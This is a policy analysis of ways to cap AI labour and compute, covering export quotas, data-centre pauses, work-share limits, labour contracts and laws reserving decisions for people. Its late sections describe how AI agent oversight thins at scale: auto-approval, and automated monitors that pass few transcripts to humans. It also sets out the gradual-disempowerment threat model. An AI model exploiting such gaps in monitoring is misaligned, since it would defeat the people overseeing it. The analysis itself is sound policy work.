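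Under that scheme, the chips freed from research would not all go to customers, because the tax would make some uses unprofitable. A government could raise the rate if jobs disappeared too quickly and lower it if fears of job losses proved exaggerated. The tax would do much less about military shifts, because a government that buys AI for its own army would be paying the tax to itself.

How to weigh the two sides depends largely on how close automated research is to runaway acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving at roughly twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). If that acceleration continues, uncapped research would soon produce AI that could do many more jobs, and a research cap might leave workers better off even though it would put more copies of today's models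 on the market. If the acceleration fades, the cap would prevent little, and the surge in deployment would still happen. Dean and Larsen's plan includes nothing to slow that surge, but a deployment tax could be added without changing the accounts, which would already record how much computing served customers.

### Whether Plan A limits deployment

Plan A is one of the durable policies that Larsen and Dean hope to reach during the year they gain. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduced it in July 2026 as a recommendation written as a scenario. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries as one of Plan A's methods.

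According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, governments first pause all new training, probably by checking that data centres only run existing models. Training later resumes on condition that companies publish their research. These first steps don't limit how many copies of a model people run.

Plan A later adds a limit on scale. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes the main terms. The countries in the agreement cap their total production of robots and computing at fourfold growth a year. In 2032 the United States is allowed 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and companies need permits, which cost around $200,000 per robot. In his interview, Kokotajlo says the purpose is to hold economic growth to one doubling a year. Plan A therefore limits total computing, but not how much of it goes to customers or how many jobs AI may take.

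The limit is also very loose. It allows fourfold growth, while the calculation speed of the world's chips has been growing 3.4-fold, so it would not slow the present expansion. It would matter only once robots and AI began to speed up factory construction. At OpenAI's 2025 efficiency, 5 billion H100-equivalents could do the work of about 73 billion digital workers. Even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, they would do the work of 4 billion, which is more than the world's workforce.

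The scenario combines a firm limit on AI's ability with a loose limit on how much AI is run. AI stops improving in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts, but the economy still grows by more than 80 percent a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. The plan deals with this mainly by sharing the gains, through a "citizen's dividend" of $45,000 in 2032, and by having many companies in many countries reach the same level of AI. It relies less on slowing deployment.

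The LessWrong review largely endorses the plan but argues that 2032 is late for the cap, because its median forecast for a large shock to employment, without regulation, is 2031. It also predicts that the robot limit will be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. This dispute would be much like the one over naval ratios. The review suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement and returning to them a year or two later.

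Letting computing grow while research is restricted creates a further danger, which the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder". Kokotajlo estimates that if the agreement collapsed, countries could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing as when they stopped. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the data centres that the other had built since the agreement. For example, each side might hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or build its own in a third country, where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

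The AI Futures Project thinks such a mechanism matters less for a limit in one country, which could last only a year or so. But the chips that serve customers can also do research, so a company released from a 15 percent cap could go back to using 64 percent of its computing for research, more than four times as much, the same day.

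## Export quotas and data-centre pauses already tried

No government has yet capped the amount of work that AI may do, but several have limited computing capacity for other reasons. The United States has set quotas on exports of AI chips to keep advanced AI away from its rivals, and Singapore stopped approving new data centres for about three years to save land and electricity. These measures provide useful evidence on whether limiting chips or data centres reduces the computing that people use or just moves it elsewhere.

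### A quota for most of the world

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) calls it one of the Biden administration's most ambitious pieces of economic and technology policy.

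The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy as many chips as they liked. Macau and about 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, could expect a refusal. So could companies headquartered there, wherever they wanted to put the chips, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Every other country got a quota.

BIS measured the quota in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Each country in the middle tier could import 790 million TPP, as the law firm's summary in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains:

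$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000 \times 8} \approx 49{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

The government rounded this figure to 50,000. Every middle-tier country got the same allowance, whatever the size of its population or economy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted exports from January 1, 2025. It described the plan as a three-year roadmap in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but did not commit to specific allowances for future years.

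The quota had large exceptions, which the White House listed in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The last column of this table converts each allowance into digital workers, using the efficiency that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025.

| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Chips allowed | Counts towards the country's quota? | Digital workers |
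|---|---|---|---|
| A small order | about 1,700 | no | 25,000 |
| All ordinary large buyers together | 50,000 | yes | 730,000 |
| The same, if the government signs an agreement with the US | 100,000 | yes | 1.5 million |
| One company that passes a national security review | 320,000 over two years | no | 4.7 million |

Small orders did not count toward a country's quota, and thirty of them would have equalled the whole quota. One approved company could have bought more than six times the quota. Companies from the allied countries could apply for a status that let them place up to 7 percent of their worldwide AI computing in a country, which the White House expected to mean hundreds of thousands of chips. The quota therefore limited buyers that the United States had not vetted, but a country with many vetted buyers could still have built a great deal of computing capacity.

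The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warns that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The White House also wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States. The stated reasons did not include jobs or the pace of economic change. The White House said that even countries such as China should have access to chips for general uses "from telecommunications to banking", which are the uses a government trying to cap AI labour would have worried about first.

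The quota would also have been a poor cap on AI labour, because it limited where chips were located but not who could use them. A bank in a middle-tier country could have sent all its work over the internet to models running in Virginia. The rule did not limit the number of chips in the United States or its 18 favoured allies, so the supply of AI labour could have grown as fast as before.

### Objections and withdrawal

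Nvidia complained that the rule would hurt American companies and help their foreign competitors. The European Commission objected that the rule gave some EU member states unlimited access and put others, such as Poland, under a quota. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the rule came out, chip experts discussed whether it would burden cloud companies and countries that wanted their own AI infrastructure, and whether the Chinese chipmaker SMIC might fill the gap in chip supply.

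The Trump administration agreed with many of the critics. It called the rule a burden on innovation and said the rule had insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The naval ratios had offended Japan in much the same way. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the administration told enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). It promised a replacement but did not issue one until 18 months later, on November 16, 2026. The replacement formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and noted that it "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

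The quota never stopped a sale, but it would probably have mattered a good deal in some countries. A data centre needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 once servers and cooling are included, so 50,000 of them need about 70 megawatts. In the ChinaTalk discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, more than 40 times as much. Not all of that was for AI chips, and vetted companies such as Microsoft could have built outside the quota. But unvetted operators in Malaysia would have had to compete with one another for the 70 megawatts' worth of chips the quota allowed.

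### Half of what American customers buy

While the Diffusion Rule was not being enforced, the United States loosened its chip export controls on China, their main target. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory, to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the terms in January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS, which had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, would now review applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

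The rule does contain a ceiling on volume. For each product, the exporter has to show that

$$\text{TPP sent to China and Macau} \leq 0.5 \times \text{TPP sold for use in the United States}$$

Both totals start from the day the product first went on sale to American customers. If those customers had bought a million H200s, for example, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must keep military users from getting access, including over the internet.

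BIS wanted to keep China's advanced computing from overtaking that of the United States. A ratio suits that purpose, but it does not limit the total. The ceiling for a chip rises whenever Americans buy more of it, and each new product that qualifies gets its own allowance. A chip's ceiling stops rising only when American customers move on to newer chips. They were already doing so, because the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best.

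There seems to have been a second ceiling that the published rule doesn't mention. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in May that ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The licence data that Congress later released fits this. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had permission to sell 75,000 chips to Tencent, and AMD about the same number to a Tencent subsidiary. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had the same arrangement. If 75,000 was a limit for each buyer, a company could get twice as many chips by going to both suppliers.

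### Approved, sold and stored in Hong Kong

On November 19, 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his powers under the export control law to publish the licence data (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, chip companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. That is nearly 18 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical friendly country. At OpenAI's 2025 efficiency, the approved chips could do the work of about 13 million digital workers if their owners used them only to run models.

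More than 30 percent of the approved chips were to go to companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military, such as Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this astonishing and doubted that the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The department pointed to the security requirements in its January rule.

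Far fewer chips arrived than were approved. In May, Nvidia had not delivered any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the three months to October 25. At about $31,000 a chip, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025, that would be fewer than 80,000 chips, or less than a tenth of the number approved. On November 17 the company announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments and did not expect to sell more in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

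The Chinese government seems to have been the main obstacle. It restricted imports of the H200 because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. It was also worried about hidden vulnerabilities, since the chips had to pass through the United States so that the American government could collect 25 percent of their value. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, drawing on Reuters, says that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The $2.4 billion in sales can't have included most of the chips in Hong Kong, because they would then have cost only about $4,000 each.

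The American ceiling may have limited how many licences BIS granted, but it probably had little effect on how many chips China received, because Beijing's limit was much lower. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent. If Beijing relented and Nvidia resumed shipments, the chips already in Hong Kong, enough for nearly 9 million digital workers, could reach mainland data centres within weeks.

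### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies could also get access to American chips by buying smuggled ones or by renting chips in other countries and using them over the internet. The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from renting overseas data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The 7 percent figure is much less certain than it looks, because smugglers hide what they do. But if the forecast is even roughly right, renting was a far bigger gap in the controls than smuggling, and it was mostly legal.

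Renting chips abroad was legal because export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company selling computing power over the internet wasn't exporting anything. Patel said in January 2025 that ByteDance was already among the largest customers of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies, and that much of the new capacity in Malaysia was for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore use the same chip a few hundred miles away.

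The rule of November 2026 tries to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the centre will give a company based in China, or another embargoed country, more than 12 million TPP of computing. That is about 750 H100s, enough for around 11,000 digital workers. The rule counts the computing at one data centre or at several linked ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, so a Chinese firm can't simply rent through a middleman.

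Suppliers also need a licence for nearly all advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The US government thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up in China, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they report every month.

Of the measures governments have adopted, this one comes closest to limiting inference compute. It covers the computing power a customer uses, whether to train models or run them, even when the customer uses data centres abroad. But 12 million TPP is only the threshold for needing a licence, and BIS can grant as many licences as it likes. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. A company might also be able to rent just under the threshold from each of many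 unconnected data centres. The rule restricts only customers from certain countries, so a data centre in Malaysia that loses a Chinese customer can rent the same chips to a Japanese one.

It is too early to know how well the rule works. Companies that already provide this much computing have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence, so many existing contracts can continue until mid-February 2027, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule may also be challenged in court. BIS earlier supported a bill giving it authority over remote access, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. China's Commerce Ministry says the restrictions break the understanding between the two presidents and has threatened countermeasures, although in late November it extended a pause on its mineral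 export controls. The Diffusion Rule lasted less than four months, so companies may reasonably wait to see whether this one lasts before they restructure around it.

### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Some of the data centres at issue in the November rule are in the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore. They are there partly because Singapore stopped approving new ones.

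Singapore is small and imports nearly all its energy. By 2020 its data centres used about 7 percent of its electricity. In 2019 the government stopped releasing state land for new data centres and held back new developments on the land it had already released. Existing data centres kept running and companies could finish projects the government had approved earlier, so new buildings continued to open for the first year or two, and the pause only slowed the growth of capacity.

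After that the limit did bind, and vacancy fell to around 2 percent or less while rents rose to among the highest in the world. Companies that already owned data centres benefited, because nobody could build new ones to compete. Customers who needed more space had to pay more or look elsewhere.

Many looked to Johor, which had cheap land, available power and short cable links to Singapore. Its data-centre capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than a gigawatt by 2024, counting projects under construction or planned. For most AI work, such as an agent taking minutes to write a program, the few extra miles of cable make no noticeable difference.

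The pause accounts for only part of Johor's growth. Singapore lifted it in January 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and most of the growth came later, when demand for AI chips was rising everywhere. Chinese companies also rented in Malaysia because they couldn't import the best chips. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, said in the ChinaTalk discussion that the Chinese company GDS was operating a data centre next to a large Nvidia cluster owned by Malaysia's YTL Power. Without the pause, some of the Chinese companies would probably have rented in Singapore instead.

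Singapore replaced the pause with a ration, which it could enlarge as its electricity supply improved. In July 2022 the government invited companies to compete for a small amount of new capacity. A year later it awarded about 80 megawatts, enough to power about 57,000 H100s, to four winners chosen partly for their energy efficiency. In 2024 it announced plans for at least another 300 megawatts. The rationing is one reason Johor kept growing after the pause ended.

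Singapore's data-centre pause worked fairly well as a way to save the country's electricity. It would have been close to useless as a way to limit AI, since most of the computing that couldn't go to Singapore could go to neighbouring countries. Even inside Singapore, the limit was set in megawatts, so an operator could do more computing with the same power by replacing old servers with newer chips, and the government would have had no reason to object.

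### Texas and proposals for a national moratorium

In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused approvals for data centres to connect to the electricity grid, with exemptions. Singapore had instead controlled growth through land. In both places, existing data centres could keep running.

A pause takes time to affect how much AI people run. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, so most of the capacity that opened in the months after Abbott's decision had already been approved. Developers in a hurry can also take their projects to another state, which is easier than moving from Singapore to Malaysia because the law, currency and export rules are the same. They are more likely to leave if the pause is long and the exemptions are narrow. Unless other states pause too, a pause in Texas would mostly move data centres elsewhere, with little reduction in the country's computing.

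A national moratorium on new AI data centres would stop developers from avoiding one state's pause by building in another. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, partly because he feared that AI would take people's jobs. His proposal is therefore closer to a cap on AI labour than anything a government has adopted. Like a law to limit AI research, it would probably need enough votes to override a veto by President Trump.

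If the moratorium did pass, it would affect more of the world's computing than the measures in Singapore or Texas could, because so much of it is in the United States. But some new projects would go abroad, as they went from Singapore to Johor, and American companies could then use those data centres over the internet unless the law also covered remote use. Existing data centres could still install better chips. The moratorium would slow the growth in the number of AI workers without setting a maximum, and the companies that already had the most capacity would gain from the shortage, as the owners of Singapore's data centres did.

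## Limits on the share of work done by AI

A work-share limit caps the fraction of work that AI may do, so it would affect jobs more directly than a moratorium on data centres. The nearest existing measures are a dockworkers' contract that restricts automation and a California law that reserves certain decisions for people.

### How the limit works

Let $A$ be the amount of work that AI does and $H$ the amount that people do, both in the same unit, such as days of human work. If AI may do at most a share $s$ of the total, then

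$$\frac{A}{A+H} \leq s, \quad\text{so}\quad A \leq \frac{s}{1-s}\,H$$

If AI's share of work is limited to 50 percent, AI may do as much work as people do. At 80 percent it may do four times as much, and at 90 percent nine times. This ratio rises faster as the limit approaches 100 percent, so small measurement errors matter more at high limits. For example, an inspector who can't tell 90 percent from 95 percent could miss an increase from nine digital workers per person to nineteen.

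The formula ties the number of digital workers allowed to the number of human workers. The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, so a 50 percent limit would allow it 135 million digital workers, and a 90 percent limit about 1.2 billion. Suppose that OpenAI's 7 million digital workers of autumn 2025 all worked in the United States and multiplied 3.4-fold a year, in line with Epoch's estimate for the world's chips. They would reach the 50 percent limit in about two and a half years and the 90 percent limit less than two years later. From then on, AI labour could grow only as fast as the human workforce, which hardly grows in most rich countries. Better software lets the same amount of computing do more work, so it would loosen a limit on computing but not a limit on work.

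A limit on the share of work done by AI doesn't necessarily protect jobs. A company with 100 employees and a 90 percent limit could keep them all and add 900 digital workers, or replace 90 of them with 90 digital workers. AI does 90 percent of the work in either case, and the company's choice would depend mostly on whether it could sell ten times as much.

The limit favours countries with more people. China has about four times the population of the United States, so the same percentage would allow it roughly four times as many digital workers if a similar fraction of its people had jobs. The United States has far more computing per person and would reach its ceiling sooner. If the limit covered military analysis, the army with the largest human staff could use the most AI, and a government could raise its allowance by hiring more analysts. Countries with many chips and few people would object,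 but the rule would at least be the same for everyone on paper, like the limits on individual ships that outlasted the national totals in the naval treaties.

### Measuring AI's share

Figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, show how much the share depends on the measure. In June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, a post on how AI is speeding up its own development. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. In September Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its AI research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads",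 doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The last column of this table applies the formula, counting all of the work in each row as AI's.

| Measure at Anthropic in 2026 | AI's share | AI work per unit of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote (May) | over 80% | over 4 |
| Research and development at AL3 or above (August) | over 90% | over 9 |
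| Research and development at AL4 (August) | 26% | 0.35 |
| Research and development at AL5 (August) | 0% | 0 |

Anthropic would have been far over a 50 percent limit or comfortably within it, depending on which row the regulator chose. The measures can also change quickly. The AL4 share had been under 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated the work by going through internal records such as Slack messages. A company facing a legal limit would have a reason to describe its work differently in such records.

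AI's share of Anthropic's code could have risen from almost nothing to 80 percent without people writing any less. Fortune also reports that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If Claude wrote exactly 80 percent of that, people wrote 1.6 times the old total; if it wrote 90 percent, they wrote 0.8 times the old total. Agents may also write longer code than people do for the same purpose, so the figure may overstate their share of the work.

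A made-up job shows how the main ways of counting differ. Suppose an engineer would need eight hours to write a piece of software alone. With an AI agent, she spends one hour giving instructions and checking the result, and the agent does the rest in 20 minutes. Her time costs $75 an hour, and the agent costs $5 for each hour of her work that it replaces, a figure within the range that Denain and colleagues gave for GPT-5.

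| What the rule counts | AI's share of the job |
|---|---|
| Hours on the clock | 25% |
| Hours of human work replaced | 88% |
| Spending on wages and AI | 32% |
| Code written | 100% |
| Decisions to accept the finished work | 0% |

Clock hours are a poor measure because a faster agent appears to do less work. Spending is easier to audit, since companies already keep accounts of wages and computing bills. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from GovAI, proposes tracking capital's share of spending on AI research as well as how researchers divide their time. But a limit on AI's share of spending allows more AI work as AI gets cheaper. At the prices in the example, if a company spent equal amounts on people and AI, the AI would replace 15 hours of human work for every hour people worked. AI would then do 94 percent of the work under a nominal 50 percent limit. The company could also raise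 its executives' pay, which would let it spend more on AI without exceeding the limit.

Output is a good measure where the units are all alike, such as containers unloaded, but a bad one for research or law. Another option is to count decisions. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. If 10,000 people each made a thousand decisions every working day, they would make only about 200 million in a month, so by a simple count AI already makes most of the decisions in such a company. Nearly all of the agents' decisions are presumably trivial, so a sensible rule would weight decisions by importance.

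Researchers have begun to build weighted measures. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 estimates how much of each occupation Claude can do, weighting tasks by their importance and by how often Claude succeeds at them. Epoch AI has proposed a detailed list of the tasks in AI research, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. Companies could use the list to sort their logs of AI use into categories such as writing code for an experiment or deciding which experiment to run next.

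Hours of human work replaced seems the best of these measures for a limit meant to protect workers, and the digital worker is based on it. Its weakness is that somebody has to estimate how long a person would have taken. That gets harder as AI takes over a kind of work, because fewer people doing it are left to compare against.

### The dockworkers' contract

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won a restriction on automation by going on strike. In October 2024, 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work for three days. The strike raised shipping prices and delayed cargo at about three dozen ports, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* (2025). The union went back to work after employers agreed to a 62 percent raise over six years, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. But the agreement depended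 on settling the automation dispute by January 15, Fortune (2025) reported.

The dockworkers' union and port employers reached a deal a week before the deadline. The union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive, but it settled for less. The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment for its whole term, and defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", Supply Chain Dive reports. Ports have more freedom to bring in other technology, but must hire new workers when they do, a person familiar with the talks told Fortune. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* likewise describes limited automation tied to job guarantees.

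Nearly 99 percent of the members who voted approved the contract, according to ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). The union and the employers' group, USMX, signed it on March 11, 2025. It runs from October 1, 2024, to September 30, 2030.

By itself, the ban on full automation is a very weak work-share limit. A terminal where one person supervised a hundred cranes would not be "devoid of human interaction." In the formula, the ban only requires $s$ to be below 100 percent, so the owner can run any number of machines per person. The hiring condition is stronger because it ties new machines to new workers, much as a work-share limit ties digital workers to people. How much it restrains the ports depends on how many workers must be hired for each machine and whether those workers have work to do.

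The contract's effect on productivity is hard to isolate. Ports can still install semi-automated cranes, so the ban denies them only the productivity a terminal with no people would gain over one with a few. The hiring condition could reduce productivity more, because an employer who has to add staff along with a machine saves less by buying it and may keep the old equipment.

Dockworkers had advantages that most people who work at a computer lack. Diverting a ship with cargo for New Jersey to another port costs money, so a strike hurts the employers at once. The union also had the support of President-elect Trump, who met its leaders in December 2024 and spoke out strongly against port automation. Even so, the union got only six years of protection. Melissa Atkins, an employment lawyer quoted by Supply Chain Dive, expects automation to remain contentious in every future negotiation.

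### California's law on firing

California has instead reserved a decision for people, without limiting how much work AI does. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer who relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it.

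National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of an AI system that goes through timecards and identifies an employee as chronically absent. A person then checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the system's output to fire her.

The law doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* expects the courts to test what it means. Once a worker or official shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. A union contract can waive the requirements if it protects workers in certain other ways. The official summary in CalMatters'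 *SB 947* (2026) also describes an exception for some aircraft, military and space work.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. He called its restrictions overly broad and objected that it would require notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

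Other bills he signed in 2026 bar hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. They also bar lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI.

None of this stops an employer from replacing its staff with AI. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* notes that the laws mostly concern how companies use AI to manage or dismiss people. A company could dismiss a thousand programmers because agents now do their work, as long as people made the decisions. A companion law, SB 951, would require it to label the layoff notice as a technology displacement and list the job functions it was automating. The state will publish summaries of these notices. They could give regulators better data on displacement, but they won't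 slow it.

Reserving a decision for people does limit quantity indirectly if each decision takes them some time:

$$\text{decisions per day} = \frac{\text{reviewers} \times \text{hours each works}}{\text{hours per review}}$$

A manager who spends ten minutes on each case can approve 48 dismissals in an eight-hour day, or about 12,000 a year. If she spends two hours on each, she can approve four a day. The California law sets no minimum time per case. The same arithmetic applies to a rule that an officer must approve every military strike. Ten officers who each spent half an hour on a target could approve 160 in eight hours, however many the AI proposed. If they spent thirty seconds on each, they could approve 9,600.

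### Protecting human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case for limiting AI's share of work. It argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. In its account, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI does these jobs better or more cheaply, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want.

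Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed mainly AI profits might also become less responsive. They also think that one part of society can't be relied on to correct another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on the state when it no longer depends on them. The argument applies even if AI is only a competitive substitute for people and not superhuman, so a capability cap at human level would not address it.

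"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI's autonomy in particular fields, and restrict its ownership of assets or participation in markets. It also suggests taxing AI revenues to subsidise human participation. To see whether people were losing influence, governments could measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision.

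Kulveit and colleagues don't say how much AI is too much, and they list finding such thresholds as an open research question. A single percentage for the whole economy may be the wrong thing to look for. A government could more safely ignore people who did half of all work but none of the policing than people who did a tenth of all work but staffed the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning seems to support reserving for people the jobs that give them leverage over those in power.

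They acknowledge that the limits would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and that the more benefits were lost, the harder companies would try to get round the limits. If only some countries adopted limits, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least influence. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps" until somebody finds a more lasting solution.

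One reply is that the process may not be gradual. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose influence. If mass unemployment led to unrest, governments might halt AI development or restrict the use of AI long before people had lost their influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would organise in time, because companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Speed matters because a sudden wave of layoffs is easier to notice and organise against than a slow decline.

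Another reply is that political influence doesn't depend so closely on economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work but have a lot of influence in most democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, pensioners have working relatives, and Norway still needs its people to staff the government and the army. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive some loss of economic leverage, which would make a loose limit more useful than it first appears. But they are weak evidence about what would happen in a country where AI does nearly all the work.

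### Getting around the limit

The easiest way to evade the limit is to employ people who take part in the work only nominally. Under a 90 percent limit that counts hours of human work, each employee allows a company to run nine digital workers. If a programmer costs at least $50 an hour and the AI that replaces her costs at most $10, nine digital workers save the company at least $720,000 over a 2,000-hour year. The company could pay someone a good salary to do nothing and still save a lot of money. A regulator would have to judge whether the employee was really working, which is hard to tell from outside when the job is supervising AI.

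Human approval can become a formality even when nobody intends it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. If code output rises eightfold, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing would need the whole working day to review as carefully. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study, found that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, though they also interrupt the agent more. In the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes in three months, so one human approval can cover more work.

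People may see almost none of what AI agents do when very many are running. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reached a person. This may be a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour, but it would be weak evidence that people had made the decisions.

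A company could also split itself up to avoid the rule if small firms were exempt. California's law on layoff notices covers only workplaces that have had 75 or more people in the past year. Many labour laws have thresholds like this to spare small businesses the paperwork. A threshold based on staff numbers would exempt the wrong companies from a limit on AI, since a firm with 70 employees could run 30,000 agents.

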